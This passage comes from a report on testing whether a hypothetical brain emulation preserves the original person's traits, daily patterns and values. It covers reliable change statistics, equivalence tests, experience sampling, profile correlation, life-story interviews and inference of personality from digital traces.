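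A good baseline avoids much of this dispute, because the original's repeated scores show directly how much she varies. The supplement to McAleavey's article illustrates this with a boy, Mac, who measures 98 cm one month and 99 cm the next. The measurement errors of eight classmates give a threshold of 1.39 cm, so the 1 cm difference is too small to show that he has grown. If someone had measured Mac himself five times on each date, the variation in his own measurements would have given a threshold of 0.69 cm, which a 1 cm difference exceeds.

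An estimate from so few measurements is uncertain, and the threshold should allow for that. With four sessions on each side, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.45, so the typical threshold for a broad trait would be about 0.60 standard deviations instead of 0.48. The higher threshold is reasonable because it avoids assuming that the original was exactly as consistent as other people. The emulation may also be more or less erratic than the original was. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* gives a more general formula, S_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which uses a separate standard error for each side. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, likewise prefers a version that allows the spread of scores to differ between the two occasions.

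### Expected changes

The basic index assumes that a person who has not changed will, on average, get the same score again. But people improve with practice, especially on tests of ability. The usual correction subtracts a control group's average change from the person's change before dividing by S_diff. *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* uses this correction. For an emulation, the controls could be living people who took the same tests on the same schedule. Their scores would reflect practice and ageing, but not the effects of discovering that one is now an emulation.

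The ordinary retest correlation cannot reveal such a shared change. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that also reflects systematic shifts. Evaluators can use it to find a practice effect, which they should then subtract, because leaving it in the error term only widens the threshold.

Extreme scores also tend to be followed by scores closer to the average, which is known as regression to the mean. A very high score is probably due partly to luck, so the same person's next score will probably be a little lower. Jacobson and Truax use the standard estimate of a true score, T = rX + (1 − r)M, where X is the observed score and M is the group's average. If the original scored 2 standard deviations above average on honesty-humility with r = .88, the best guess for her true score, and so for a faithful emulation's score, is 1.76 standard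 deviations above average. A basic index would wrongly report a reliable fall in about 6.5 per cent of such cases and a reliable rise in about 0.6 per cent, instead of 2.5 per cent each. Averaging several baseline sessions reduces this bias, and evaluators can remove the rest by comparing the emulation's score with the original's estimated true score.

If the baseline is old, the largest complication is that the person may really have changed since it was taken. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* (Abbiati and Cerutti, 2023) followed 244 Swiss medical students from their first year to their sixth. Openness changed reliably in only 4.5 per cent of them, about what error alone would produce, but conscientiousness did in 20.5 per cent and neuroticism in 25.8 per cent. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* (Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues,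 2016) tested 234 Spanish pupils at 12 and again at 15. Neuroticism changed reliably in 22.2 per cent of them and conscientiousness in 34.6 per cent, nearly all of whom became less conscientious.

A reliable change from a trait baseline taken six years earlier is therefore weak evidence of a copying error, particularly if the original was young. Evaluators can correct for ordinary change by subtracting the average change and setting the threshold from a retest correlation over the same number of years. In the medical students, neuroticism fell by about 0.3 standard deviations on average and had a six-year correlation of .57, which gives a threshold of about 1.8 standard deviations around the expected fall. That threshold would keep false alarms near 5 per cent, but it would detect a shift of one standard deviation only about 19 per cent of the time. Testing the original again shortly before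 the scan is much better than correcting for the years since the baseline.

### Many traits at once

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If each of the HEXACO's 25 facets has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 72 per cent. The problem also arises with small sets of measures. In *Beyond the Group Mean*, a study of people before and after cosmetic surgery, 5 of the 39 controls, who had no surgery, changed reliably on at least one outcome.

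The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted 5 per cent equally among the 25 tests. Each facet gets 0.2 per cent, so its RC must exceed 3.09. This holds the overall false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, but with one session on each side, the threshold for a facet rises to 1.9 standard deviations and the chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation drops from 37 to 7 per cent. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the largest difference at 5 per cent divided by 25, the next at 5 per cent divided by 24, and so on, and stops at the first difference that fails its test. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported changes, so it suits a first screening better than a final verdict.

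Retesting the emulation on the flagged facets can catch some false alarms, but not those caused by errors in the baseline. If the person misread several questions on modesty before the scan, every later test of the emulation will show the same difference. An evaluator should therefore use some of the baseline sessions to find suspicious facets and the others to confirm them.

A multivariate test checks for change in the whole profile by adding up the squared RCs of all the facets. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the sum for 25 facets exceeds 37.7 only 5 per cent of the time. In practice, a low mood affects several facets together, so the calculation has to weight the differences by how the errors correlate. That requires retest data from a large group, because 25 facets have 300 pairwise correlations to estimate.

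The summed test is better at detecting a change spread across many facets, and the Bonferroni method is better at detecting a large change in one. With one session on each side, if every facet has shifted by half a standard deviation, some up and some down, the summed test would detect the change about 60 per cent of the time and Bonferroni about 25 per cent. If a single facet has shifted by two standard deviations, the summed test would detect it just under 40 per cent of the time and Bonferroni just under 60. A diffuse reconstruction error probably looks more like the first case and a targeted edit more like the second, so an evaluator has reason to run both tests and divide the 5 per cent between them.

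The Spanish study shows how a profile test can miss a change concentrated in one trait. Ibáñez and colleagues simulated 50,000 people with unchanging profiles to estimate how much profiles vary through error alone, then compared each pupil's Big Five profile with that range. Between 3.9 and 6 per cent of the pupils exceeded the limits for the profile's overall level, spread or shape. Chance alone would produce about as many, since each limit was set to exclude 5 per cent of unchanged people. Yet the same pupils' average conscientiousness had dropped by 0.8 standard deviations. The four steadier traits may have diluted the drop, or the simulated limits may have been too wide.

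### Showing that nothing important changed

An RC between −1.96 and 1.96 does not show that the emulation is the same as the original. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, labels such results "indeterminate". He defends the index as simple, widely used and often close in its results to more complicated methods, but insists that nobody should make a decision about a client on the index alone. His defence is persuasive when the index is used to detect change, but the index is poor evidence of sameness, because the less reliable the test, the more easily an altered emulation would pass.

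An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Evaluators first fix a tolerance, which is the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then have to show that the true difference is smaller than the tolerance in both directions, and each direction gets its own test at the 5 per cent level. In practice, they calculate a 90 per cent interval around the observed difference,

(x₂ − x₁) ± 1.645 × S_diff

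and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance. (The interval is 90 per cent because each of the two tests leaves 5 per cent outside it.)

Suppose the tolerance for a broad trait is half a standard deviation, and the person and the emulation have each taken the test once. With r = .88, the interval around the difference between their scores extends 0.81 standard deviations either way. Even if the two scores are identical, the interval runs from −0.81 to +0.81, which exceeds the tolerance at both ends, so no result could establish equivalence.

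An emulation needs at least three sessions on each side to have any chance of passing. With four, the interval shrinks to ±0.40, so the two averages must lie within 0.10 standard deviations of each other to pass, and a perfectly faithful emulation would manage that only about 31 per cent of the time. It needs nine sessions on each side to have at least an 80 per cent chance of passing.

Both kinds of test can give positive results on the same data. Suppose the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations and many sessions have brought S_diff down to 0.1. RC is then 3, so the difference is real, but the interval from 0.14 to 0.46 lies inside the tolerance, so the difference is also small enough to ignore. With few sessions, usually neither test is positive, and the result is inconclusive.

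Half a standard deviation is only an example, and statistics cannot supply the right tolerance. Jacobson and Truax held that the standard for an important change has to come from outside the test, for instance from whether peers and relatives can recognise the change. The tolerance for an emulation should also depend on what it will be trusted to do. A slight fall in honesty-humility may matter little if the emulation is a companion but a great deal if it controls a company's accounts. Evaluators have to set the tolerance before they see the emulation's scores, so that they cannot choose one that produces the verdict they want.

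The more traits an emulation must prove equivalent on, the more likely a faithful one is to fail. The 5 per cent level needs no correction, because requiring equivalence on every trait gives an emulation no extra chances to pass by luck. With nine sessions each for the original and the emulation, a faithful emulation would pass on all six broad HEXACO traits only about 36 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. Raising that to 80 per cent takes 14 sessions each, or seven baseline sessions with the original if evaluators can test the emulation without limit. Seven sessions at two-week intervals would take the original about three months. If she was scanned after only two, a faithful emulation would have just a 31 per cent chance of passing on any one trait, even with unlimited testing of the emulation, and the evaluators would have to accept a wider tolerance or leave the question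 open.

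## Do a person's daily patterns identify them better than trait scores?

A trait score can show that a person ranks above 83 per cent of people on honesty-humility, but not when or with whom she is honest. Researchers who take the idiographic approach observe one person many times and look for regularities in her behaviour, which may hold for nobody else. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and very friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. A test of average aggression would therefore not detect that an emulation had switched from one pattern to the other.

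### Experience sampling

Psychologists usually record daily patterns by experience sampling. A phone or other device prompts the participant several times a day, for days or weeks, and each time she rates how she is acting or feeling. She might rate from 1 to 7 how talkative she has been in the past half hour. Phones can also log some behaviour automatically. The ratings measure personality states, which *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) defines as having the same content as traits but applying to much shorter periods.

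Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that a typical person's behaviour differs more from one occasion to another than people's averages differ from each other. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a six-day study of more than 900 people, differences between people made up only 16 per cent of the variation in extraversion and 26 per cent in neuroticism and agreeableness. The rest was variation within people, including measurement error. How people rank relative to each other also changes with the situation. Fleeson cites correlations of at most .3 to .4 between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, so the most talkative person at a party is often not the most talkative in a seminar.

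A person's states vary from moment to moment, but their distribution is stable. Fleeson found that people's average states in one week typically correlate at about .9 with their averages in another. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* reports three of his earlier studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait, but people differed consistently in how widely their states spread and in the shape of the distribution. For example, one person might be moderately sociable nearly all the time, while another might be silent for days and then the centre of attention.

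A person's average is a better baseline than their spread. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, personal averages for neuroticism, extraversion and openness correlated at .93 to .96 from one week to the next, while the spreads correlated at .67 to .82. Under the reliable change index formula, a correlation of .95 gives a threshold of 0.62 standard deviations, and a correlation of .70 gives 1.52. The threshold for a broad HEXACO trait tested once is 0.96. The 0.62 threshold is probably too low for an emulation, because adjacent weeks of a settled life contain much the same people and events.

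An emulation's days might be very different from the original's. Fleeson found that people whose extraversion varied more also reacted more to situations that call for it. An emulation that spent its days alone in a virtual flat could therefore show low average extraversion with little variation, even if it would behave at a party exactly as the original did. Evaluators would need to record the situation at every prompt and compare behavior in similar situations.

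### If-then signatures

Walter Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright included the situation in their descriptions of people. They looked for patterns such as "if A happens, she does X, but if B happens, she does Y", which they considered a kind of signature. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes their main test, at a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer approached the child in a friendly way, or an adult gave praise, a warning or a time-out.

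Nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so that difference doesn't distinguish one child from another. The researchers therefore compared each child with the others in the same situation. A score of 0 meant average aggression for that situation, and 1 meant one standard deviation above average. They calculated each child's pattern of scores twice, from separate sets of incidents, and correlated the two. If children differed only in their overall aggressiveness, the remaining ups and downs would be noise and would not recur in the second set.

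The patterns recurred, but only moderately. The average correlation was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive relative to the others when a peer was friendly. The correlations for verbal aggression and compliance were just as high across the three unpleasant situations alone, so the patterns did not merely reflect a difference between pleasant and unpleasant situations.

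These averages are good evidence that such patterns exist, but a pattern of five points is a weak basis for judging an individual. Two unrelated five-point patterns correlate beyond ±.88 about 5 per cent of the time. Child 9's correlation of .89 is just above that limit, and Child 28's .49 is well below it. More observation would help. If each of the two patterns used about half of the 167 hours, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that a verbal aggression pattern would need nearly 700 hours of observation to match the HEXACO's reliability of .88.

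The camp was also a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, so its figures may not carry over to adults. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed a study of conscientiousness in 63 college students. Among students who considered themselves consistent, the patterns correlated at nearly .5 between occasions, but among the others the correlation was trivial. Some originals may therefore have no usable signature for a given trait. Alternatively, the researchers may have sampled situations that meant little to the second group. The camp researchers chose situations by asking children and staff to describe particular children and noting qualifications such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The original's colleagues and family could supply similar qualifications before the scan.

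If-then patterns should be more useful than overall averages for testing an emulation, because evaluators can stage the relevant situations. If the tax lawyer was patient with confused juniors and cutting with arrogant partners, evaluators can introduce the emulation to both kinds of person. The comparison assumes that these situations mean the same thing to the emulation as they did to the lawyer. They may not, because an emulation that depends on an arrogant partner for electricity may find him less provoking.

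### Person-specific networks

Mischel and Shoda attribute these signatures to a stable network of beliefs, feelings and goals that activate one another. Two people can have the same feelings equally often and still differ in what each feeling leads to. Irritation at noon may lead one person to withdraw at three o'clock and another to argue.

Statisticians can estimate links of this kind from experience-sampling data by predicting each state from all the states at the previous prompt:

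xᵢ(t) = cᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ(t − 1) + eᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the level of state i at prompt t, bᵢⱼ measures how strongly state j at one prompt predicts state i at the next, cᵢ is a constant, and eᵢ(t) is the part of xᵢ(t) that the model doesn't predict. Five states give 25 links. The links show which states tend to follow which but don't prove that one causes another, since a difficult meeting could produce both the irritation and the withdrawal.

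Estimating so many links takes a lot of data. If the states are standardised and only weakly related to each other, the standard error of each link is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs of successive prompts. With 100 pairs, the error is 0.1, and a link of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in one link, an evaluator would need about 390 pairs each from the original and the emulation. Six prompts a day give five pairs, because the night interrupts the sequence, so the original would have to answer every prompt for 11 weeks. Checking all 25 links with a Bonferroni correction would roughly double the number of pairs needed.

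The same arithmetic limits how well a network can replicate within one person. Suppose her true links vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two networks estimated from 100 pairs each would correlate at only about .5, even if nothing about her had changed, and 400 pairs each would raise this to about .8. Chance alone would therefore often produce a poor match between the original's network and the emulation's. The stable patterns at the camp don't show that networks replicate, because they concern behaviour in given situations and not the links between states. The original would need to complete two long recording periods to show that her network replicates before anyone used it as a baseline.

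### Profile correlation

Profile correlation compares everything in two records at once. Unlike a retest correlation, which covers many people and one trait, it covers one person and many traits or questions:

Q = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are her two scores on trait or question i, and x̄ and ȳ are her averages on each occasion. Henry and colleagues calculated Q across all 100 HEXACO questions for each participant in their 13-day retest. The median was .66. The average was .69 for native English speakers and .62 for the rest. We could expect a faithful emulation that answered the questionnaire once to score near .66 rather than near 1.

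Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Are Some People More Consistent?*, followed 21,616 people in four panels for up to 12 years and found that some were persistently more consistent than others. A standard of .66 is therefore too strict for some originals and too lenient for others. Each original's own retest gives a better standard.

Wright and Jackson point out that Q reflects only the shape of a profile, not its overall level or spread. If an emulation scored one point higher than the original on everything, Q would still be 1. They therefore also calculate D² = Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², which would detect the shift.

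A high Q can also come from answers that most people share. Nearly everyone claims to be more honest than irritable, so even strangers' profiles resemble each other. Researchers distinguish this normative part of a profile from its distinctive part, which is how far the person scores above or below the average on each trait. In the invented example below, each score is the average of a person's answers to several questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

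| | Honest | Kind | Adventurous | Irritable | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Original | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Emulation | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Stranger | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Wherever the original is above average, the stranger is below it by the same amount, and vice versa, yet their raw profiles correlate at .60. Subtracting the first row from each of the others removes the average profile. The original becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5), the emulation (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, 0) and the stranger (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, −0.5). The stranger's correlation with the original falls to −1. The emulation's falls from .96 to .71 because it has lost two of the original's four differences from the average.

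The raw correlation also depends on how the questionnaire words its traits. Scoring "calm" and "careful" instead of "irritable" and "careless", and reversing the answers to match, would lower the raw correlation between the original and the stranger from .60 to −.11. For this reason, Wright and Jackson advise against comparing raw profile correlations across studies. The HEXACO's .66 is a raw correlation, so we can't tell from it how much of the agreement was distinctive.

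*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* subtracts the average score on each trait, then divides the difference by the trait's standard deviation so that traits on which people differ widely don't dominate. It does this separately for men and women under and over 30. For an emulation, evaluators should calculate the average from living people of the original's sex and age and subtract it from both profiles.

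### Identification and change detection

Singling out one person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers that each rule out half the remaining people. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* estimates that IQ tests and personality inventories yield between 1 and 100 bits, which it considers far too little to preserve someone's identity.

Suppose an evaluator has the trait profiles of a thousand people, including the original, and looks for the one closest to the emulation's. If the profiles cover only the six broad HEXACO traits, each measured with a reliability of .88, on average about ten of the 999 strangers will be closer to a faithful emulation than the original is. If the profiles use daily averages on the Big Five, about twelve strangers would be closer if those averages correlated at .90 between weeks, and two or three if they correlated at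 .95. With a questionnaire that measures 25 facets, each with a reliability of .81, the original would be the closest match at least 96 per cent of the time. These calculations treat the traits as independent, but facets of the same trait overlap, so the real success rate for facets would be lower.

By these estimates, daily patterns don't clearly identify people better than trait scores do. The number of separate characteristics in the record matters at least as much as how the evaluator measured them. Adding spreads and if-then signatures to the daily averages should help, though each is less reliable than an average. The questionnaire takes about 11 minutes and the daily record takes weeks, so the questionnaire is the better starting point for anyone who only needs to recognise the original.

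Detecting a change in one of her characteristics is much harder than identifying her. If copying shifted one of the 25 facets by a standard deviation, the original would still be the closest match at least 91 per cent of the time, because a typical stranger differs from her on nearly every facet and the altered emulation differs on only one. The expected profile correlation, with the average profile removed, would fall only from .81 to .79. A Bonferroni-corrected test of the separate facets would detect the shift 7 per cent of the time. A profile correlation can show overall similarity but not similarity on any specific trait (*Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, 2025).

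A match between a person and their emulation is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed, whether it comes from a questionnaire, a daily record or a brain scan. An evaluator could match the tax lawyer's emulation to her by its talkativeness, moods and punctuality even if it had her old ranking of values. Her daily record would show the difference only if it also covered what she did when a patient's interests conflicted with her career.

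## Can life stories and digital traces record what a person valued?

The tax lawyer's scores could show that she now ranks benevolence first, but not that her brother's death was the reason, or what she would refuse to do even for her patients. To learn such things, psychologists ask people to tell their life stories. Dan McAdams, who developed the best-known method, describes people at three levels. In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person*, he argues that traits, the first level, yield little by themselves beyond a "psychology of the stranger". The second level is personal concerns, such as what someone is striving for, how she copes with trouble and what she values in a particular part of life. The third and most individual is her life story.

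Psychologists call a person's life story their narrative identity. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) defines it as an internalized, evolving story that combines a reconstructed past with an imagined future and gives a life some unity and purpose. People choose and interpret memories partly to give a plausible account of how they became who they now think they are. A life story can therefore be good evidence of what someone values today even when it is an unreliable record of their past.

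### The Life Story Interview

A researcher can collect such a story in two hours or less with the script in McAdams's *The Life Story Interview*. The interviewer first asks the person to imagine her life as a book, name two to seven chapters, and explain how each leads to the next. The person then describes eight scenes: a high point, a low point, a turning point, a good and a bad childhood memory, a vivid adult memory, a time she acted wisely, and a religious or mystical experience. For each scene, she explains what happened, what she thought and felt, and what it shows about her.

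The interviewer next asks about her plans and any long-term project, then about her greatest challenge, a health crisis, her worst loss and her greatest failure or regret. The fifth part deals directly with values. She describes her moral, religious and political views, explains how they developed, and names what she considers the most important value in human life. Finally, she looks for a theme that runs through the whole story and says what the interview was like.

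Trained coders score the transcript for agency (the teller controls her life, achieves things or influences others) and communion (love, friendship, belonging). They also count redemption sequences, in which something bad leads to something good. McAdams and McLean give the example of a woman who said her father's death brought her closer to the rest of her family. Contamination is the opposite pattern, in which something good turns bad.

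Coders agree much better about which events a story contains than about its themes. *How stable is the personal past* (Köber and Habermas, 2017) reports a Cohen's kappa of at least .95 for judging whether a later story repeated an earlier episode, and .74 to .84 for sorting episodes into 97 types. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For themes, *Can a Commercial Video Game Prevent Depression* reports intraclass correlations of only .58 for agency and .67 for redemption. Its participants wrote roughly five lines on each of three scenes, which gave coders little evidence, and full interviews may allow better agreement.

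Averaging the scores of three independent coders would raise reliability from .58 to about .81, and averaging six would raise it to .89, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. This reduces only the error from coders' disagreements, and the original might still have told a more confident story on another day. The same coders should score the original's and the emulation's transcripts in mixed order, with every reference to the scan removed, so that they don't know whose story they are reading.

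Even perfect coding of these themes would miss some changes of values. The lawyer could tell a story about winning cases as a tax partner, and at the charity she could tell one about forcing a hospital to hire more nurses. Both would score high on agency. McAdams and McLean report that middle-aged adults with a strong commitment to future generations tend to tell more redemptive stories, so themes and values are related, but only loosely. An evaluator interested in values should also have coders record whom the teller was trying to help in each scene, what she gave up, and what she was ashamed of.

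### Which events people retell

Köber and Habermas studied 164 people in six age groups, the youngest aged 8 and the oldest about 65 when they joined. Participants wrote their seven most important memories on cards, then talked about their lives for about 15 minutes without interruption, explaining how they had become who they were. The four youngest groups did this twice within two weeks in 2003. They did it again in 2007 and 2011, when the two adult groups also took part. Coders divided each story into episodes and counted how many appeared again in a later story.

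The group that began at age 20 repeated the following shares:

| Interval | Seven most important memories | Episodes in the life story |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 65% | 60% |
| 4 years | 22% | 40% |
| 8 years | 21% | 39% |

Köber and Habermas treat the two-week figures as something like retest reliability. Even over that interval, the young adults left out two in five episodes. Over the longer intervals, whole life stories were more stable than lists of memories, probably because a chronological story gives each event a place and brings the next one to mind. Life stories were also more stable in older participants. Over the four years to 2011, participants who were about 45 by the end repeated 60 per cent of their episodes, and those who were about 69 repeated 63 per cent.

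A faithful emulation will therefore omit many events that the original mentioned. The stories in this study had about 19 episodes on average. If the original had a 60 per cent chance of repeating each one, independently of the others, a faithful emulation would usually repeat between 7 and 15 of them. An emulation that had lost a quarter of those memories would repeat 8 or 9 on average, which is within that range. People often leave out events they remember well, and Köber and Habermas could not tell how much of the instability was due to forgetting. Free retelling is thus a weak test of memory, and evaluators need to ask about the missing events directly.

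How consistently people report the same memories depends heavily on the wording of the request. Köber and Habermas cite a study in which students wrote about ten key scenes and repeated only 22.5 per cent of the events after three months and 17.2 per cent after three years. But when other researchers asked women once a year for their earliest memory, 82 per cent named the same event over four years. A person has only one earliest memory but could choose among dozens of events for a "high point". The original should therefore answer some narrow questions as well as the broad ones in McAdams's script.

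Some repetition is also weak evidence about the individual. After a correction for age, participants in the full sample repeated about 65 per cent of the episodes about standard milestones, such as starting school or marrying, and 52 per cent of the others. Most people's stories contain these milestones, so an emulation could match the original on them just as strangers' personality profiles match. It is better evidence if the emulation recounts a quarrel that only the original would have thought worth telling.

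Köber and Habermas point out that when people have a fixed amount of time to tell their life story, new events displace old ones. An emulation would have at least one large new event to report, being emulated, so the interviewer should ask it to tell its life only up to the day of the scan.

### Whether themes persist

The themes of a life story last longer than the choice of events. The students who repeated so few scenes took part in *Continuity and Change in the Life Story* (McAdams et al., 2006). After three years, their stories showed substantial continuity in complexity and emotional tone, and moderate continuity in agency and personal growth. Someone who once described winning a race may later describe passing an exam, and present both as victories over people who doubted her.

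Longer studies also found some stability in life-story themes. Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, followed 172 people for up to 12 years. Participants' rank order was moderately stable over four and eight years for fulfilled agency, fulfilled communion and unfulfilled agency. Over 12 years, only fulfilled communion still showed modest stability. Unfulfilled communion followed no clear pattern. Ture, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agency and Communion Across Nine Years of Middle Adulthood*, interviewed 128 adults at about 55, 60 and 65 and coded 1,913 scenes. They found no significant change within people in either theme. This is encouraging, but as with the reliable change index, failing to detect change doesn't prove equivalence.

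Large events can change the themes of a person's life story. In *The life story from age 26 to 32* (2018), 72 people described three scenes from their lives at both ages. The stories' features were moderately stable overall, but communion (themes of connection with others) and positive tone rose, especially among those who had become parents. Waking up as an emulation is a bigger change of role than becoming a parent, so a shift in tone is weak evidence of a copying error.

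A person's view of the events in their life can also change while the events they recount stay the same. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment* follows one patient with avoidant personality disorder. Before therapy, she described complications at her birth, poor health, bullying at school and a year abroad. Afterwards, she described all of these again and added a break-up and her decision to seek help. Her average agency score rose from 1.32 to 2.15, a change that a memory test would have missed. Similarly, if an emulation recalled every event correctly but no longer blamed itself for the worst of them, only comparing its interpretations with the original person's would reveal the difference.

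### Reasons, exceptions and conflicts

The transcript is probably more useful than the theme scores for judging values. A value questionnaire gives the lawyer a score for benevolence. In an interview, she might explain that she left her firm because the nurse on her brother's ward had 14 other patients, and that she blames the hospital's managers, not the nurse. An emulation that was just as benevolent but blamed the nurse would get the same score, yet run the charity quite differently.

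She might also mention an exception, such as that she tells families the truth about medical mistakes but once kept silent because a dying man had asked her to. This shows that, at least in some cases, she ranks a patient's wishes above telling the family the truth. Evaluators can build informative new cases from the exception, for example by asking what she would do if the patient were not dying, and put them to her before the scan and to the emulation afterwards.

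Regrets are useful for a similar reason. People seldom regret an action unless it violated something they care about, and their answers to the interview's question about failure often involve a conflict between two values. If the lawyer regrets working through her brother's last birthday, she is judging her former priorities by her present ones. The interview also covers how her views have changed, so a single interview can show that she once held those former priorities and gave them up. An evaluator who finds them in the emulation would then recognise that they came from her past.

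These explanations are still self-report. A person may sincerely give an admirable reason for a choice she made out of habit. The listener also affects the answer. McAdams and McLean describe experiments in which people told more personal and elaborate stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones, and they note that stories told purely to entertain contain little reflection on meaning. If an attentive interviewer questions the original and a distracted one questions the emulation, the emulation may look shallower than it is. Two baseline interviews with different interviewers would show how much the original's reasons depend on who is asking.

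### Lifelogs and mindfiles

Records made as events happen depend less on what someone remembers or chooses to tell. Lifelogging means recording one's life continuously and more or less indiscriminately. Around 2000, the computer engineer Gordon Bell and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began MyLifeBits, a lifelogging project. Bell digitised his letters, papers, photographs and home videos, then added phone calls, web pages and messages as they came in. He also wore a SenseCam, a small camera that took pictures automatically through the day.

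A lifelog is good for dating events and checking claims. It could confirm when the lawyer first visited her brother's ward, and show that she has missed most family dinners even though she says her family comes first. A faithful emulation should reproduce that gap between principle and practice, which neither an interview nor a questionnaire would reveal. But the camera wouldn't record whether she was thinking about her brother or a client while she was in the ward.

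Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who founded the Terasem movement, wants to use such records to recreate people. She calls a person's collected digital record a "mindfile" and the software that would bring it to life "mindware". According to Communications of the ACM, she expects a "mind-clone" to result if the mindware accurately reflects the personality and mannerisms in the mindfile. The same article includes the concession that an individual's entire data set "is still not a repetition of that individual", because algorithms must tie the data together. A mind-clone would not be an emulation in this report's sense, since nobody would have copied the brain.

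In 2012 Rothblatt announced the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, which was meant to run for decades. Psychologists would review a person's recorded interactions, interview the software built from them, and judge whether the two were comparable. The plan allowed for about 25 hours of material before and after. In 2025 Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* published Ruben Novoa's "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?"

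Rothblatt's experiment is about consciousness, but a similar panel could judge character. Twenty-five hours is far more than most tests allow, and experienced psychologists might notice a change that nobody had thought to measure. But their approval would mean little until they had shown they could detect a real change. To check this, evaluators could give the panel recordings of the lawyer from before and after she changed her priorities, with all mention of her job and her brother removed, and ask whether the two sets show the same values. If the panel could not detect the change, its approval of her emulation would be no evidence that the emulation had her present values. The panel would also need material withheld from the mindware's makers.

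### Inferring traits and values from traces

The best-known evidence that computers can judge personality from digital traces comes from Facebook. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question Big Five test. They trained a statistical model to predict the scores from the pages, products and people each volunteer had "liked". The model's predictions for volunteers left out of the training correlated with their test scores at .56 on average, compared with .49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. With 10 likes, the model did better than a typical colleague; with 70, better than a friend or flatmate; with 150, better than a family member; and with 300, about as well as a spouse.

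The comparison was somewhat unfair to the friends, because their questionnaire had only ten questions. The study also measured accuracy by agreement with self-report, so the model was learning to predict how people describe themselves. A correlation of .56 is too low for judging an individual. The typical error is √(1 − 0.56²), or 0.83 standard deviations, so a person's real score could easily lie 1.6 standard deviations from the estimate. A good questionnaire has a much smaller margin of error, so it is the better choice for somebody who is about to be scanned.

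Phone data and text have done no better so far. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl and colleagues logged 624 people's calls, app use, music and movements for 30 days. Their Big Five predictions had a median correlation of .37 with questionnaire scores. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Peters and Matz gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training either model for the task, and the average correlation was .29. Newer models may extract more from the same posts, but none can recover a motive that did not affect what the person wrote.

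Text may be more useful for values. *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) asked 767 people to write freely about what mattered to them and to complete a standard value questionnaire. Themes in the writing predicted people's everyday behaviour better than the questionnaire did. The participants were asked to write about their values, so the result supports using essays and interviews more than it supports collecting old messages.

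Old traces can show what someone was like years ago, which a questionnaire taken now cannot. If the lawyer never took a value test before her brother's death, her letters might still show when her priorities changed. An evaluator could then tell whether an emulation had returned to her former priorities or acquired ones she had never held.

### Could rich records be enough?

One can argue that records could be enough to reconstruct a person, because every recorded choice rules out some of the people she might have been. When the lawyer spent a Sunday with her brother instead of billing a client, she showed how much she valued time with him. Few rankings of values would fit decades of such choices. Her messages to different people would also show what she told one and hid from another. Nobody could read so much material, but AI systems can. Researchers have used interviews of about two hours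 to build simulations that give many of the same survey answers as the people interviewed, and a lifetime of records contains thousands of times more material than such an interview.

A record shows what someone did or published but leaves the reasons open. Twenty years of 70-hour weeks could mean that a lawyer loved winning, feared poverty, or was paying for a relative's care, and more weeks of the same kind wouldn't show which. These motives would lead her to act differently only if something changed, such as inheriting a fortune. If nothing like that happened, her records don't contain the answer.

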